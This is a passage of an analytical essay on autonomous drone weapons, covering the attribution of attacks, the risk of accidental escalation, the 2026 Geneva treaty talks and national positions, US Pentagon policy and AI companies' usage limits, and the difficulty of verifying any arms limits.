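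Deterrence also requires the victim to know whom to punish. Satellites can detect where a long-range missile took off, but a small drone launched from a few kilometres away is much harder to trace. Its wreckage may not identify the attacker either, since both sides in Ukraine use the same Chinese parts. Nobody claimed the 2023 attack in Homs. When drones closed Copenhagen's airport for several hours in September 2025, Danish authorities could not quickly establish who had sent them.

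A large attack would leave more evidence, such as purchases, vehicles and people who talk. But investigators might need weeks to find it, and a government under attack may retaliate sooner against whichever enemy seems most likely to be responsible. A state that wanted its swarm to deter others would instead need them to know that the drones were its own.

Autonomous weapons could also start a fight without anyone deciding to. Suppose two countries patrol their border with a combined 1,000 autonomous drones, and each drone has a one in 10,000 chance per day of wrongly opening fire. A mistaken attack would happen about every ten days. With people in charge, most such incidents would end with a protest to the other side. If the other side's drones automatically fired back, the two sides might exchange fire hundreds of times before an officer understood what had happened.

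There is little evidence on how autonomous drones affect escalation. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a 2020 study by the American research institute RAND, describes a single war game in which the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. But when Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump said he called off a retaliatory strike because killing an estimated 150 people would have been out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. Losing drones may therefore be less likely to start a war than losing pilots, provided that people still decide whether to retaliate.

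### The Geneva talks

The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Members add rules for particular weapons in separate protocols, such as the one that bans blinding lasers. They decide by consensus, so any member can block a new protocol.

In 2023 the members asked a group of experts to draft "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). That wording left open whether the result would be binding. In September 2026 the 128 countries agreed on a non-binding text, according to *128 countries agree on framework for global rules on autonomous weapons* (The News International, 2026).

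In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiation on an AI weapons treaty in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year, according to *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026). Peru's ambassador, due to chair the relevant committee, suggested 30 days spread over two years. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) adds that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject on 29 October.

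The conference to decide on the next step opened in Geneva on 16 November and ended before dawn on the 21st. The most detailed account is Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). He works for an organisation that wanted a treaty, so his judgments are partisan, but his description of how the text changed is useful.

| Stage | What the experts would do |
|---|---|
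| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mostly restating existing law |
| Friday night | Produce an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

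The experts have 2027 and 2028 to write this instrument, and members will decide whether it is binding only after the drafting is finished, according to Jurist. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, told reporters that the work should establish which weapons the law of war forbids and which it allows with restrictions, as AFP reported in *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). This is some progress since 2023, when the experts were drafting only elements of an instrument, but the most important question from that year, whether the instrument will be binding, is still open.

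### Who wants what

Russia argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons and raised procedural objections from the first day. It would not accept the words "negotiate" or "prohibitions and restrictions", according to Løvold.

**The United States** preferred voluntary rules and national controls. Diplomats told the Guardian that the US was more willing than Russia to look for a compromise, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). Israel also opposed binding rules.

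**China** expressed support for a new protocol, or at least willingness to accept one, according to Bot Mutiny. This may not restrict China much. In a 2018 paper, it described the weapons it wanted to prohibit as combining several features, including that nobody could stop them once started and that they learned by themselves in unexpected ways. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, and a drone with a stop button would fall outside the description.

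**The states seeking a treaty** are a large majority, but counts differ. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (Farge, 2026) gives around 100. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 130, according to *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026). The larger number must include countries outside the convention, which has only 128 members.

The positions of France and Germany are unclear. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026) reports that they joined 50 states that called in October for a strict negotiating mandate, but the same site's account of the conference lists them among countries that resisted a binding law. They may have changed their position, or they may have been willing to start negotiations without promising to accept the result.

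Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one without the countries that object. Some campaigners called for this on the last day of talks, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026). Countries frustrated with the convention under which these talks are held negotiated a separate landmine treaty in 1997, and more than 160 eventually joined. But Russia, China and the United States never did, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave because they feared Russia. A drone treaty made this way could also lose members on dangerous borders, where farmers would most need its protection.

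Even a binding protocol would not cover many of the attacks that threaten people's homes and land. The drones over Kherson have human pilots, so rules for autonomous weapons would not apply to them, and existing law already forbids attacks on civilians. The convention covers wars, including civil wars, but not riots or other internal unrest. A government that used autonomous drones to clear protesters or evict farmers in peacetime would probably not violate the convention, though it could violate human rights law.

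### American rules and company limits

The Pentagon's 2023 directive allows autonomous weapons, but commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person does not have to approve each attack. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Some weapons are exempt, such as supervised ones that defend a base, and the deputy defence secretary can waive the reviews in urgent cases. The Pentagon has also set up a working group on autonomous weapons, according to Bot Mutiny. The directive is department policy, so a defence secretary can change it without asking Congress.

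AI companies have also set their own limits, and Anthropic's led to a public dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026. Anthropic had a defence contract worth up to $200 million but did not allow its AI to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted suppliers to permit any lawful use. Amodei replied that fully autonomous weapons might one day be important for national defence, but that current AI was not reliable enough to control them.

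When Anthropic refused to drop the two limits in February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a designation officials normally reserve for firms that a hostile government might exploit. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked these measures.

OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon at the height of that dispute. It too announced a limit on autonomous weapons, but the contract wording it published barred its AI from directing them only where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. The directive gives the Pentagon wide latitude on this, so the limit adds little to the government's own rules. Anthropic's limit would have stopped uses that the government considered legal.

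Companies can also abandon their limits. OpenAI removed its general ban on military use in January 2024, and Google dropped its promise not to develop AI for weapons in February 2025. The limits would do little to stop the production of cheap drones, because the onboard software is narrow and easy to obtain. They matter more for planning and coordinating an attack by very many drones, if that requires the most capable AI. A government could also use models that anyone can download, which their developers can't withdraw.

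### Could anyone verify limits?

A limit on the number of drones would be very hard to verify. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. It let inspectors count missiles, bombers and submarines, which are large and expensive and take years to build. Small drones are much easier to hide. At Ukraine's stated rate of production, a country could make 100,000 in four days, so it could obey a limit of that size and still exceed it within a week of deciding to. Inspectors would have to monitor factories as well as stockpiles, and many manufacturers could claim to be making camera drones.

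Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, whether by design or in practice, according to Edwards. Such a ban would protect civilians more directly than a limit on numbers, but inspectors would have to check software, because a drone that attacks trucks and one that attacks people can have the same body, camera and computer. An army could change the program after the inspectors had left. Governments would also be reluctant to show their code to rivals, who might find ways to fool it.

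Inspectors might do better after an attack. Ukrainian specialists said that code in the drones used against Zaporizhzhia showed which objects the drones could recognise. Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a more systematic method in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013). Armies would record each attack, including the operator's command, and immediately deposit a digital fingerprint of the record. If another country questioned the attack, inspectors could ask for the record and use the fingerprint to check that nobody had altered it. This would suit a drone that stays in contact with its operator, but if a drone had no radio, the army would have only its records from before the launch.

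A ban can work without inspections. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers has none, and armies have largely obeyed it, but those lasers were never very useful. Drones that attack soldiers are useful, so a ban on targeting people would require armies at war to give up something that works and trust an enemy to do the same.

Monitoring components would reveal only enormous drone programmes. The magnets for a million drones would be less than 0.03% of a year's world output and would go unnoticed among sales to makers of cars and appliances. Suppliers would probably notice only orders for parts for about a hundred million drones. The Chemical Weapons Convention handles a similar problem by making companies declare certain chemicals and admit inspectors, but it covers a short list of chemicals, while drone motors and cameras are in ordinary products everywhere. For the next few years China, as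 the main supplier, could enforce a limit on parts better than any inspectors could, but it would have little reason to apply the limit to its own army.
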